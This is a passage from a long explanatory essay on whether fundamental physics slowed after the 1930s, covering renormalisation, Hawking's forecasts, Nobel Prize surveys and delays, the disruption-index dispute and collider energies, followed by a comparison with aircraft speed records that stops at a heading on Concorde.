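Einstein wanted to replace quantum mechanics, not extend it. He hoped to derive both electromagnetism and gravity from a single field, and around 1931 this seemed close. If he had succeeded, Weart writes, general relativity and quantum mechanics would both have become shadows of a deeper theory. Einstein spent half his life on the project, but neither he nor anyone else has solved the problem in the form he posed it. By 1981 quantum mechanics was more firmly established than ever.

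He was not alone among the older generation. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in a recollection reproduced on nLab, an online encyclopaedia of mathematics and physics, says that the usual roles were reversed around 1950. The young were conservative, and the revolutionaries were old men, among them Einstein, Dirac, Heisenberg, Born and Schrödinger, each with a crazy theory that he thought would explain everything.

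The most serious argument for a new theory came from quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles. An electron's interaction with the electromagnetic field around it contributes to its mass. When theorists added up the contributions from photons of every possible energy, the total was infinite. The last time a theory had given an infinite energy, for the glowing oven, the idea of the quantum had resolved the problem, so physicists could reasonably suspect that another drastic change was coming.

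In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford used microwaves to compare two energy levels of hydrogen that should be equal according to Dirac's equation. They found that the levels differ by about four millionths of an electronvolt. An electron in these levels is bound by 3.4 electronvolts, so the discrepancy, now called the Lamb shift, is about one part in a million. To explain it, physicists needed the theory that gave infinities.

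The method that made this possible is called renormalisation. Suppose that the calculation includes only photons up to some energy limit, L. Then

measured mass = bare mass + correction(L)

The bare mass is the mass the electron would have without its field. The correction grows without limit as L increases, but no experiment can measure either term on the right separately. Theorists therefore put the measured mass into their equations in place of the sum. The correction for an electron in a hydrogen atom is slightly different from that for a free electron. Both corrections grow without limit as L increases, but the difference between them approaches a finite value, which is most of the Lamb shift. Hans Bethe used this method in 1947 for a rough calculation of the shift and came within about 2% of the modern figure. Richard Feynman, Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, Julian Schwinger and Dyson then developed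 a systematic version of the method.

Hawking calls the procedure rather arbitrary and complains that it cannot predict the electron's mass or charge, which physicists have to measure. To this extent, the critics of 1930 were right that something was missing. But they had expected the infinities to force physicists to abandon quantum mechanics, and theorists instead learned to calculate with it more accurately. Weart warns against dismissing this as only a better way to calculate, since that is all any theory is in the laboratory.

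### Weart's verdict on the next fifty years

In 1981 Weart concluded that the previous half-century of physics had not been like the one before it. In 1931 most physicists had thought that the electron and the proton, with perhaps the neutrino, completed the list of fundamental particles. They were then surprised by the discovery of mesons, strange particles and quarks, and by evidence that some processes are not symmetrical between left and right or between past and future. But none of these surprises compared in scope with quantum mechanics, because none overturned an established system of ideas. Schweber (2016), in *On Kuhnian and Hacking-Type Revolutions*, also stresses continuity. He describes the physics of the late 1970s, when the Standard Model took shape, as the culmination of joining quantum mechanics to special relativity.

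Weart writes of the positron as something physicists already knew about in 1931, but Anderson discovered it in 1932. Aaserud, in *Niels Bohr as fund raiser*, calls 1932 the "miraculous year" of nuclear physics. In that year physicists also discovered the neutron and first used a machine to split nuclei. Those who in 1931 expected great discoveries about the nucleus therefore got them almost at once, but they were wrong about what kind of discoveries these would be.

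The verdict also depends on counting revolutions rather than gains in knowledge. In 1931 astronomers did not know whether red giants were young stars or old ones, and by 1981 they understood the life of a star in detail. The theory of solids had grown from very little into an explanation of why everyday materials look and feel as they do. Weart compares such work to settling empty territory rather than overthrowing a government, and thinks some of the period's finest physics was of this kind. He also wrote that historians might one day place 1981 in the middle of a slow revolution in the theory of forces, and that it was impossible to predict from the record whether another leap was coming.

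### What experts failed to expect from applied physics

Forecasts about the uses of physics, by contrast, predicted too little change. Millikan told The New York Times in 1931 that the greatest change of the past two generations had been the replacement of muscle power by electricity, and that he could not imagine physics causing another change as large in the next two. He expected the big changes to come from biology. Weart credits physicists of the time with foreseeing widespread television, better transport than steamships and some kind of industrial robot. But they had little idea of what computers would do, or that about a quarter of American physicists would one day work fairly directly on military research.

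In September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms as a source of power was talking "moonshine". He was right about every process then known. The year before, at his laboratory, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with accelerated protons. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the proton's own energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used vastly more energy than the reactions released.

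He did not allow for an undiscovered process, although the particle that would drive it, the neutron, was already known. As Aaserud explains, a nucleus repels protons but not neutrons, so neutrons can cause nuclear reactions at much lower energy and cost. Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding one element after another with neutrons in 1934. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons had turned uranium into much lighter elements, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split, a process now called fission. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts and two or three new neutrons. If two of those neutrons split other nuclei, the number of fissions doubles at every step, and about eighty doublings are enough to split the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium.

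The physicists who expected too much of fundamental theory also underestimated its applications. The first atomic bombs exploded in 1945, less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech. Leo Szilard, for one, had doubted Rutherford at the time. He later recalled reading about the speech in a newspaper and realising within weeks that a neutron chain reaction would overcome Rutherford's objection, though he did not know which element could sustain one. It is debatable whether the bomb, nuclear power and the computer together changed life as much as electricity did, but Millikan had not thought anything of the kind imaginable.

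### Hawking's forecast of a complete theory

Half a century later, on 29 April 1980, Stephen Hawking asked whether physicists might have a complete and unified theory by the end of the century. He was giving his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, in the chair that Dirac had once held. Johnston (2018), in *Hawking on the end of theoretical physics*, sums up Hawking's answer as "maybe". In the lecture, Hawking told the story about Born as a warning, then argued that there were now grounds for cautious optimism.

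Hawking's candidate was N = 8 supergravity, a theory that relates gravity to a fixed family of other particles. He acknowledged that its 28 force-carrying particles were enough to include those that carry the strong nuclear force, but only two of the four that carry electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force. He therefore had to suppose that many of the particles physicists treat as elementary are composites, and no accelerator was likely to be powerful enough to check this.

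A simple extrapolation would have predicted more undiscovered layers of structure than Hawking assumed. He listed the layers physicists had found as they probed matter at higher energies: atoms at a few hundredths of an electronvolt, electrons and nuclei at a few electronvolts, protons and neutrons at about a million, and quarks at about a billion. That is a new layer for every three or four powers of ten. Experiments had reached 10¹⁰ electronvolts, and he expected gravity to end the sequence at 10²⁸, which leaves room for about five more layers at the same rate. Hawking admitted that assuming only one or two might seem naive, but he relied on the mathematics, because supergravity seemed to be the only way to unify gravity with the other forces and only a few versions of it existed. Experiments have confirmed neither guess, since they have found no layer beneath the quarks, and no complete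 theory has appeared.

He ended the lecture with an extrapolation of his own. If computers kept developing at their recent rate, he said, they might take over theoretical physics altogether, and the subject might continue without human physicists. He suggested that physicists might not have much more than twenty years left in the field, but in 2000 they were still doing theoretical physics.

Supergravity lost its following in the mid-1980s, when theorists turned to string theory, which describes the basic objects as tiny vibrating loops. Nobody had shown that supergravity failed. Hawking recalled an estimate that the decisive calculation would have taken a good graduate student 300 years. White notes that by 1988 Hawking was writing about what would follow "if" physicists found a complete theory, and no longer "when". In *The Theory of Everything*, a talk he gave in Toronto in April 1998,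 Hawking admitted that physicists would not have one by 2000. He said that in 1980 he had put the chance of success within twenty years at 50-50, and that he now gave the same odds for the twenty years from 1998. That period ended in April 2018, a month after his death.

By then Hawking had given up the forecast itself. In 2002 he said he now doubted whether a finite set of principles could ever describe the universe. String theory and supergravity had turned out to be parts of M-theory, a collection of theories that each work only under some conditions, with no single version that covers everything. He also drew an analogy with Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Gödel's proof relies on statements that refer to themselves, and a physicist's model of the universe is itself part of the universe it describes.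 The analogy is suggestive but falls well short of a proof, and Hawking worded it cautiously. He said he was now glad that the search would never end.

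## How far fundamental physics slowed after the 1930s, and why

Weart's 1981 judgment that no later discovery compared in scope with quantum mechanics was a historian's opinion. Other researchers have since used surveys, Nobel Prize records and citations to try to measure whether discoveries in physics became less important.

### How physicists rank the Nobel discoveries

In 2018 the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen published a survey in The Atlantic. They showed physicists pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries, such as the neutron and the cosmic microwave background (the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang), and asked which had contributed more to scientific understanding. According to the method description reproduced on the blog Nanopolitan (2018), 93 physicists from leading university departments judged 1,370 pairs, or about 15 each. Collison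 and Nielsen dated each discovery by the year of the work rather than the prize, and calculated how often physicists would rank a discovery from one decade above one from another.

Clancy reports in *Science is getting harder* that physicists gave the 1910s to the 1930s the highest scores, and that the scores have broadly declined since. Chemists and life scientists, asked the same question about their own fields, ranked the second half of the twentieth century above the first, with no clear trend within the second half.

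Hindsight could explain part of the result. Physicists have had ninety years to see the value of quantum mechanics, and they all learn it as students. Physicists surveyed in 1910 would probably have underrated Planck's quantum, which Auerbach left out of his tables that year. But chemists and life scientists also judge old discoveries with hindsight, and they did not prefer the early decades.

The sample is a more serious problem. A decade contains only about ten physics prizes, so one or two great discoveries can raise its score. Einstein won his prize mainly for work on light quanta, and the committee never honoured relativity, so the survey probably understates the early decades. It may also miss later progress. Physics World mentions the complaint that the prizes left out most of geophysics, astrophysics and mathematical physics. Lab Manager's *Nobel Prize-Winning Work Is Concentrated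 in Minority of Scientific Fields* describes a study in which John Ioannidis and colleagues found that five fields, including particle physics and atomic physics, took more than half of the science prizes from 1995 to 2017 but produced only about 10% of the papers. If physicists moved into other fields after the 1930s, a survey of prizes would record little of what they found there.

The survey also doesn't measure the number of discoveries, because the committee gives about one physics prize a year however good the year was. Clancy argues that with more scientists producing candidate discoveries, the best one should be better, and the pool grew enormously after 1950. By this reasoning, even the flat scores in chemistry and medicine suggest that discoveries of a given importance became harder to make.

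Collison and Nielsen stopped at the end of the 1980s. They explain, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize, too few to score. That count looks too low, because physics alone had at least five by then: a new state of matter in ultracold gases (1995), the accelerating expansion of the universe (1998), the masses of neutrinos (1998), graphene (2004) and gravitational waves (2015). But they were right that the committee had mostly been honouring older work.

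### The longer wait for a prize

Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *The Nobel Prize delay*, measured the time between each discovery and its prize.

| Field | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | Over 20 years, before 1940 | Over 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

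They fitted an exponential curve to the delays and found that delays grew by 1.2% a year in physics, doubling about every 58 years, and by 0.8% a year in the other two fields. They also extended the trend in laureates' ages and calculated that by 2100 the average physics laureate would be older than the average life expectancy. This extrapolation cannot come true, because the Nobel Foundation doesn't give prizes to people who have already died.

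Becattini and colleagues think the delay suggests that groundbreaking discoveries in fundamental science are becoming rarer. They reason that longer lives, longer training and a growing number of scientists affect all fields about equally, so something else must explain why physics changed more than medicine. However, whether physics changed more depends on the measure. The share of prizes for work more than 20 years old rose fastest in physics, but the share for work less than ten years old fell by a factor of five in medicine and four in physics.

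A backlog would also lengthen the wait. If physicists made three prizeworthy discoveries every two years and the committee honoured one a year, oldest first, 20 of the 60 discoveries would still be waiting after 40 years. A new discovery would then wait 20 years, up from nothing at the start, although the rate of discovery never changed. The real committee can honour at most two discoveries a year. According to National Geographic (2014), the astrophysicist Martin Rees also interprets the trend in the opposite way to Becattini and colleagues.

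They thought this explanation unlikely. The committee still honours some discoveries quickly, such as graphene, which won after six years, and they doubt that it would pass over an advance as great as relativity while rewarding lesser work. But the committee did pass over relativity while rewarding lesser work. Clancy adds that discoveries from the 1980s do not stand out in the survey, though the committee has had plenty of time to honour them. The delay is therefore consistent with a slowdown in physics but is poor evidence for one by itself.

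### The age of the discoverers

In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) calculated the ages at which 525 Nobel laureates, 182 of them physicists, did their prize-winning work. The average age was 36.9 for physics done before 1905 and 50.3 for physics done after 1985. The share of physics laureates who had done the work by age 40 rose from 60% at the start of the twentieth century to a peak of 78% in 1934, then fell to 19% by 2000. Chemistry and medicine had no comparable peak.

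Two other measures peaked at almost the same time. The share of prize-winning work with an important theoretical component was highest in 1933, at 46%. In 1935, highly cited physics papers referred to newer literature, relative to papers in other sciences, than in any other year. Jones and Weinberg suggest that a revolution makes some older knowledge unnecessary, so young people need less training to reach the frontier of the field. Heisenberg, for example, nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew little classical electromagnetism, and two years later he founded quantum mechanics without it.

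The study dates the end of an unusual period in physics to the mid-1930s, partly from citation data that are independent of the Nobel committee. This agrees with Weart and with the survey. The results don't measure how much physicists discovered, because work done at age 50 can be as important as work done at 25.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a much broader claim in Nature. The Economist recounts that they analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and concluded that both had become far less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century. Their measure, the CD index, assumes that later authors who build on a disruptive paper stop citing the work that came before it. If F later papers cite only the paper itself, B cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R cite only its references, then

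CD = (F - B) / (F + B + R)

With F = 60, B = 20 and R = 20, the index is 0.4. It runs from -1, when everyone who cites the paper also cites its sources, to 1, when nobody cites the sources. Park and colleagues counted citations over the five years after publication. In the physical sciences, the average index fell from 0.36 in 1945 to zero in 2010.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) traced the fall to papers for which the database lists no references. Such a paper has no recorded sources for later papers to cite, so B and R are zero, and a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had left 972,161 papers with this score out of the published histogram, although the averages included them. If such papers shrank from 30% of a database to 5%, and every other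 paper scored zero, the average would fall from 0.30 to 0.05 without any change in how scientists work.

Holst and colleagues checked 100 of these papers and found that 93 had references that the database had missed. When they removed all papers with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared. They also shuffled the citations at random, without changing how many each paper made or received, and the average still fell in much the same way.

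Park, Leahey and Funk defended their finding in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They noted that Holst and colleagues had used a different, free database, and that a fifth of its entries that could be matched were editorials, obituaries, books and other items that were not research, including 456 "For Dummies" guides and several children's books. When they applied their critics' statistical correction to the original data, they still found that disruptiveness fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which is close to the 0.091 gap between the average paper (0.040) and the average Nobel-winning paper (0.131).

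Nature published the criticism and the reply together on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, Park's business school. By then the critics had softened their title to say that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, though VUB, their university in Brussels, still announced that almost the entire decline disappears. The two sides disagree less than that announcement suggests. The corrected fall of 0.082 is statistically solid, but it is less than a quarter of the 0.36 fall in the original averages for the physical sciences. The figures are not fully comparable, since the corrected one covers all fields and allows for other changes in citation habits. Most of the original drop was probably an artefact, but a smaller decline probably remains.

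Even that remainder is open to question. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) argues that the index falls as the literature grows, because papers with more references are more likely to cite both an earlier paper and its sources. But *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline, including some that didn't use citations. The 2023 paper's three authors also co-wrote this inventory, and the search for studies began with works that cite that paper or three related ones. The list also includes studies of car models and Japanese woodblock prints, which provide little evidence about physics.

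The evidence for physics conflicts. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 647,000 papers in the American Physical Society's journals, which found a steady decline from the 1940s onwards. Holst and colleagues examined a smaller set from the same journals and found that the decline almost vanished when they excluded the papers that score 1. The society's data include only citations among its own journals, so an American paper of 1945 that cited only European journals appears to have no references.

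Larrègue and Gingras (2026) raise a more basic objection in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, rejecting the index as a measure of innovation altogether. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 method for calculating the behaviour of electrons in materials contributed to a Nobel Prize, yet the paper that introduced it scores -0.22 on the index. The 2023 data also begin in 1945, so they cannot show whether physics slowed after the 1930s.

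### What physicists achieved after 1932

The best reason to doubt that fundamental physics slowed soon after 1932 is the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles and every known force except gravity. Between 1932 and 1973, physicists developed the first working theories of the strong force, which holds the nucleus together, and the weak force, which causes beta decay.

Much of the work came in six years. In 1967 Steven Weinberg, followed by Abdus Salam, described electromagnetism and the weak force as two aspects of a single force. Their theory relied on an idea Peter Higgs and others had proposed in 1964, that a field filling all of space gives particles their mass. Few physicists paid attention until 1971, when Gerard 't Hooft showed that renormalisation removes the infinities from theories of this kind.

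The strong force had seemed too strong for theorists to calculate its effects. In 1968 experimenters at Stanford fired electrons at protons and found that some bounced off at large angles, much as Rutherford's alpha particles had bounced off gold. The proton therefore contained small, hard objects, which turned out to be quarks. In 1973 David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer showed that the force between quarks grows weaker at short distances, so theorists could calculate what happens in violent collisions. The same year, experimenters at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, saw neutrinos scatter in a way that Weinberg's theory required and Fermi's did not allow.

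Experimenters then found the theory's remaining particles: the carriers of the weak force in 1983, with masses close to those predicted; the top quark in 1995; and the Higgs boson in 2012. This was a great achievement, even if it doesn't count as a revolution. Weart ranked it lower because it left quantum mechanics and special relativity intact.

Discovery in fundamental physics therefore continued after the 1930s, and the sharper slowdown came in the mid-1970s. Theorists had predicted nearly every elementary particle that experimenters have found since then. The main laboratory result that the Standard Model did not accommodate is the 1998 discovery that neutrinos have mass.

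Astronomers did better. In 1964 they found the cosmic microwave background, which persuaded most of them that the universe had a hot beginning. They also showed that most matter is dark, meaning it neither emits nor absorbs light, and in 1998 they found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Ordinary matter makes up only about 5% of the universe's energy. These discoveries concern the basic contents of the universe, but no one has yet turned them into new laws of physics.

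Other physicists applied the laws they already had. At Bell Laboratories in 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first transistor, a switch with no moving parts that relies on the quantum theory of solids. Ten years later, Bardeen and two colleagues explained why some metals lose all electrical resistance when cold, a puzzle since 1911. Lasers followed in 1960. This is what Weart meant by physicists settling new territory. Such work hardly counts as fundamental physics in the sense of a search for basic laws, but anyone who measured progress by practical effects would say that physics sped up.

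### A theory that leaves few anomalies

Physicists in the 1920s had many measurements that no theory explained, but their successors have almost none. The Standard Model's prediction for the strength of the electron's magnetism, for example, agrees with the measured value to about one part in a trillion. In Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries*, the science writer John Horgan calls physics a victim of its own success. In his view, the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating is the only finding of recent decades that might lead to a new revolution.

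That may be too strict, since the Standard Model doesn't include gravity or dark matter, or explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. But physicists have much less evidence to guide them on these problems than they had on the older ones. Fermi, for example, could check his theory of beta decay against a measured curve. Dark matter is known only through its gravity, and as far as anyone can tell, it could consist of particles more than twenty powers of ten lighter than an electron or of objects heavier than a planet.

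Predictions also take longer to test. Anderson found the positron about a year after Dirac proposed it, but detecting Pauli's neutrino took 26 years and detecting the Higgs boson took 48. Both later discoveries required machines that did not exist when the particles were proposed. Such waits also delay prizes. The Nobel committee honoured Higgs and François Englert only in 2013, after the particle was found.

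### Higher energies and larger machines

Physicists need high energies to see small things. A photon's wavelength is inversely proportional to its energy, and the same is true of any particle moving at nearly the speed of light, so resolving details a tenth of the size takes ten times the energy. Creating a heavy particle takes at least the energy equivalent of its mass, which for the Higgs boson is 125 GeV (billion electronvolts).

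In Lawrence's cyclotron, a magnet bent the paths of protons into a circle and a modest voltage pushed them twice on each turn, so many small pushes added up to high energy. The method fails at high energies because protons close to the speed of light fall out of step with the voltage. Engineers solved this by adjusting the magnets and timing as the particles sped up, and by replacing one huge magnet with a ring of smaller ones.

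They then faced another difficulty. When a fast proton hits one at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, and little is left for making new particles. At high energies,

collision energy = √(2 × 0.94 × beam energy)

in GeV, where 0.94 is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. Four times the beam energy gives only twice the collision energy. If two beams of equal energy meet head-on, the whole energy of both is available. The last column of the table gives the energy available for new particles. The first four machines fired protons at targets at rest, and the last two collided beams.

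| Machine | Year | Length of ring | Beam energy (GeV) | Available energy (GeV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence's cyclotron | 1931 | 0.9 m | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Bevatron, Berkeley | 1954 | 120 m | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Proton Synchrotron, CERN | 1959 | 628 m | 28 | 5.5 |
| Main Ring, Fermilab | 1976 | 6.3 km | 400 | 26 |
| Tevatron, Fermilab | 1987 | 6.3 km | 900 | 1,800 |
| Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN | 2022 | 27 km | 6,800 | 13,600 |

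The available energy doubled about every two and a half years from 1931 to 1987, but only about every twelve years from 1987 to 2022. Much of this slowdown was due to cost. Physicists in the United States had begun building the Superconducting Super Collider, a ring 87 km around with an available energy of 40,000 GeV. If it had opened around 2000, the old pace would have very nearly continued. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and the estimated cost had risen above $11 billion. The LHC, which reused an existing tunnel, cost about 5 billion Swiss francs to build, excluding its detectors.

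Each earlier jump had come from a new idea as well as a larger budget, and the best ideas worked only once. Colliding two beams instead of hitting a target raised the available energy seventyfold between the Main Ring and the Tevatron, in the same tunnel. No comparable trick has followed. For a ring of magnets, the limit is simple:

beam energy in GeV = 0.3 × magnetic field in tesla × bending radius in metres

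The LHC's magnets were designed for 8.33 tesla and its bends have a radius of 2,804 metres, which together give a beam energy of 7,000 GeV. Fields have risen less than fivefold since the Main Ring, so most further gains in energy have to come from a larger radius.

Many theorists expect the next important energy to be around 10¹⁶ GeV, because the measured strengths of the three forces in the Standard Model, extrapolated to higher energies, become roughly equal there. This suggests that the three are a single force. With the LHC's magnets, a beam of that energy would need a ring with a radius of 4 × 10¹⁵ metres and a circumference of about 2.7 light-years. Magnets of 11 tesla, about the strongest that engineers have built for an accelerator, would reduce the circumference to two light-years. Even that figure is far too low, because protons radiate energy as they bend. The loss per turn is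 negligible in the LHC, but it grows with the fourth power of the energy, and these protons would lose all their energy long before completing one turn.

Cosmic rays still reach higher energies than any accelerator. The most energetic carry about 10¹¹ GeV, and when one strikes a proton in the atmosphere, the available energy is about thirty times that of the LHC. But only about one such particle lands on each square kilometre per century. Anderson found the positron from a few lucky tracks in a small cloud chamber, but a laboratory might wait thousands of years for a single particle at these energies.

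Physicists can also study very high energies indirectly, by looking for their rare effects at low energies. Theories that unite the three forces generally predict that protons decay, though extremely slowly. Since 1996, physicists have looked for such decays in up to 50,000 tonnes of water at Super-Kamiokande, a detector in Japan. They have found none, which rules out the simplest of these theories but doesn't show what should replace them.

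### Colliders and searches in 2025 and 2026

No laboratory expects to exceed the LHC's energy soon. CERN's schedule called for the LHC to stop in mid-2026 and restart around 2030, with far more collisions but almost the same energy. In 2025 CERN published a feasibility study for a ring 91 km in circumference, which would start by colliding electrons with positrons in the late 2040s. This first stage would cost an estimated 15 billion Swiss francs. Its collision energy would be at most 365 GeV, much less than the LHC's, because it is meant to measure the Higgs boson and other known particles very precisely. A proton collider of about 85,000 GeV could follow in the same tunnel in the 2070s. If it does, the next sixfold increase in energy will have taken about half a century.

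In December 2025 a European advisory group recommended the electron machine as CERN's next large project, and a decision on building it is expected around 2028. Chinese physicists had planned a similar collider, but the government left it out of its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. In the United States, a committee of the National Academies recommended in 2025 that the country prepare to host a collider for muons, heavier relatives of the electron. Muons radiate much less than electrons, so their collider would need a smaller ring, but they decay in about two millionths of a second, and nobody has built such a machine.

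The searches have mostly found nothing new. Many theorists had expected the LHC to reveal heavier partners of the known particles, which would have explained why the Higgs boson is so light. By 2025 experimenters had ruled out some of these partners up to masses above 2,000 GeV in the simplest versions of the theory. They had found dozens of new combinations of quarks but no new elementary particle since the Higgs boson. Physicists using LUX-ZEPLIN, a dark matter detector in South Dakota containing seven tonnes of liquid xenon, had not found any collisions between dark matter and the xenon either.

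The most promising anomaly of recent years was in the magnetism of the muon. In 2021 experimenters at Fermilab confirmed that it was slightly stronger than theorists had calculated, and many physicists hoped that unknown particles were responsible. The final measurement, in June 2025, was accurate to 127 parts per billion. By then theorists had recalculated the expected value with a different method, and the new value agreed with the measurements.

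A stronger hint came from astronomy in March 2025, when the team behind DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that the acceleration of the universe's expansion is weakening. If so, the simplest explanation for the acceleration, that empty space has a constant energy, is wrong. The statistical strength ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which other data the team included, below the five that physicists usually require before they call something a discovery.

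## Aircraft speed from 1903 to 1976 and since

Progress in aircraft speed is easier to measure than progress in physics, where researchers have never agreed on a unit of discovery. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which certifies flying records, has kept a list of top speeds since 1906. The record speed rose for seventy years and then stopped rising.

### The official records

On 17 December 1903 Orville Wright flew 120 feet in about 12 seconds, into a wind so strong that his ground speed was only 11 km/h. Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official speed record in Paris three years later. The table lists some later records.

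| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | piston engine and propeller | 41 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin | piston engine and propeller | 204 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | piston engine and propeller | 429 |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 (seaplane) | piston engine and propeller | 709 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | piston engine and propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | turbojet | 976 |
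| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | turbojet | 1,822 |
| 1962 | Mikoyan-Gurevich Ye-166 | turbojet | 2,681 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | turbojet working partly as a ramjet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | turbojet working partly as a ramjet | 3,530 |

A turbojet compresses air with spinning blades, burns fuel in it and pushes the hot gas out of the back. A ramjet has no compressor, because at high speed the aircraft's motion compresses the air enough. The SR-71, an American spy plane, had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed, because some of the air bypassed the later stages of the compressor.

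Nobody has officially flown a crewed jet faster since the 1976 flight. FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, the archive entry for that flight, lists the record as retired, but only because the federation changed its rules.

### What the curve predicted

The airspeed record rose by a factor of 85 from November 1906 to July 1976, which is 6.4 doublings, or one every 10.9 years. Another fifty years at that pace would have brought 4.6 more doublings and a record of about 86,000 km/h by July 2026.

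The starting point is a little unfair, since Orville's brother Wilbur flew at about 60 km/h in 1904. Starting from his speed lengthens the doubling time to 12 years and lowers the forecast to about 60,000 km/h. Both forecasts are well above escape velocity, the roughly 40,300 km/h at which an object leaves the Earth for good. Flight in the ordinary sense ends at about 28,000 km/h, above which an aircraft's wings would have to push it down to keep it from climbing away from the Earth. The roboticist Brooks argues in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that people reached the Moon with rockets, which work on different principles, and that no improvement to aircraft would have taken them there.

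A forecaster in 1976 had some warning of a slowdown, because the speed record had risen by only 6% since 1965. A forecaster in 1965 had much less warning, since the record had doubled every eleven years over the two decades since the first jet record. At that pace it would have reached about 6,800 km/h in 1976, nearly twice the actual figure. Extrapolating from the earliest years would have produced a much larger error. Between 1906 and 1913 the record doubled every three years, a pace that would have taken it to about 77,000 km/h by 1939, a hundred times the actual figure.

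### One S-curve for each type of engine

The overall curve is made up of several shorter ones. Propeller aircraft became eighteen times faster between 1906 and 1939, but most of the gain came before 1934. In 2017 a heavily modified P-51, a Second World War fighter, reached 855 km/h, only 13% faster than the piston-engine record of 1939.

Turbojets followed a similar path. Their speed record rose by about a third in the ten years to 1955, while engineers learned how to exceed the speed of sound. It then rose by 71% in less than three years, but by only 19% in the four years after that. The record for aircraft with the SR-71's type of engine started high and rose by just 6%.

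The overall curve kept rising because a new type of engine was ready when progress with the old one slowed. Extrapolating the curve therefore meant predicting that engineers would keep inventing new types and that someone would keep paying for them. The two new types after 1939 together produced 2.2 doublings of speed. At that rate, reaching 86,000 km/h would have taken about four more types of engine.

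### Drag, heat and the limits of each engine

The force that air exerts against a moving aircraft is

drag = ½ × air density × speed² × area × drag coefficient

Doubling an aircraft's speed at the same air density takes four times the thrust and, since power is thrust multiplied by speed, eight times the power. The flow of heat into the aircraft's skin also grows with roughly the cube of speed. Near the speed of sound, shock waves form and raise the drag coefficient.

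This problem affects the propeller before the rest of the aircraft, because the propeller's tips move forwards and around at the same time. Suppose a three-metre propeller turns 25 times a second on an aircraft flying at 755 km/h. The tips circle at 236 metres per second while moving forwards at 210, so their combined speed is 316 metres per second, or 93% of the speed of sound at sea level. If the aircraft goes much faster, shock waves at the tips waste most of the extra power.

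Jets avoid that limit, and they can reduce drag by climbing. The SR-71 set its record at 80,600 feet, where the air is less than 4% as dense as at sea level. But thin air doesn't solve the problem of temperature. When air comes to rest against an aircraft or slows down inside an engine, its energy of motion turns into heat:

temperature = outside temperature × (1 + 0.2 × Mach number²)

The formula uses temperatures in kelvins and the Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound. It does not include air density. The outside air at the SR-71's altitude is normally about 221 K (-52 °C), so at Mach 3.29 the formula gives 700 K (427 °C).

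In an interview published as FAI's *Eldon Joersz* (2016), the record pilot said that his engines' compressors had a temperature limit of 427 °C, which he reached at about Mach 3.29. He and his crewmate had hoped for 2,200 mph and fell short by about 6 mph. The cockpit glass became too hot to touch for long, even through a pressure-suit glove. At twice the speed, the air would have reached more than 1,600 °C, hot enough to melt steel.

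Ramjets can fly faster than the roughly 3,500 km/h that Astral Codex Ten describes as their fundamental limit. An uncrewed ramjet, the Lockheed X-7, exceeded Mach 4 in the 1950s. The compressor limited Joersz's speed, and a pure ramjet doesn't have one. But a pure ramjet can't take off, because it produces no thrust at rest. A faster crewed jet therefore needed a second engine, a rocket or a carrier aircraft, as well as materials that could take the heat. Building one was difficult and expensive, but physics did not rule it out.

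### Why nobody paid for the next engine

Astral Codex Ten's other explanation for the long halt, that nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster, is better. Even the SR-71's cost was hard to justify. Lockheed built only 32, and Joersz recalled that there were always people who thought the aircraft too expensive to keep flying. Others wanted to keep it in the public eye, which is partly why the record flights took place. The Air Force briefly considered flying one around the world, but burning so much fuel during an energy crisis would have looked bad.

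Armed forces had paid for most of the increase in speed since 1939, and by the 1970s they had other ways to do what they had used fast aircraft for. Satellites could photograph an enemy's territory without risking a pilot, and ballistic missiles could deliver a warhead far faster than any bomber. A new aircraft engine would have had to compete with these alternatives at a time when anti-aircraft missiles had made high speed a less reliable defence.

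### Airliners and Concorde

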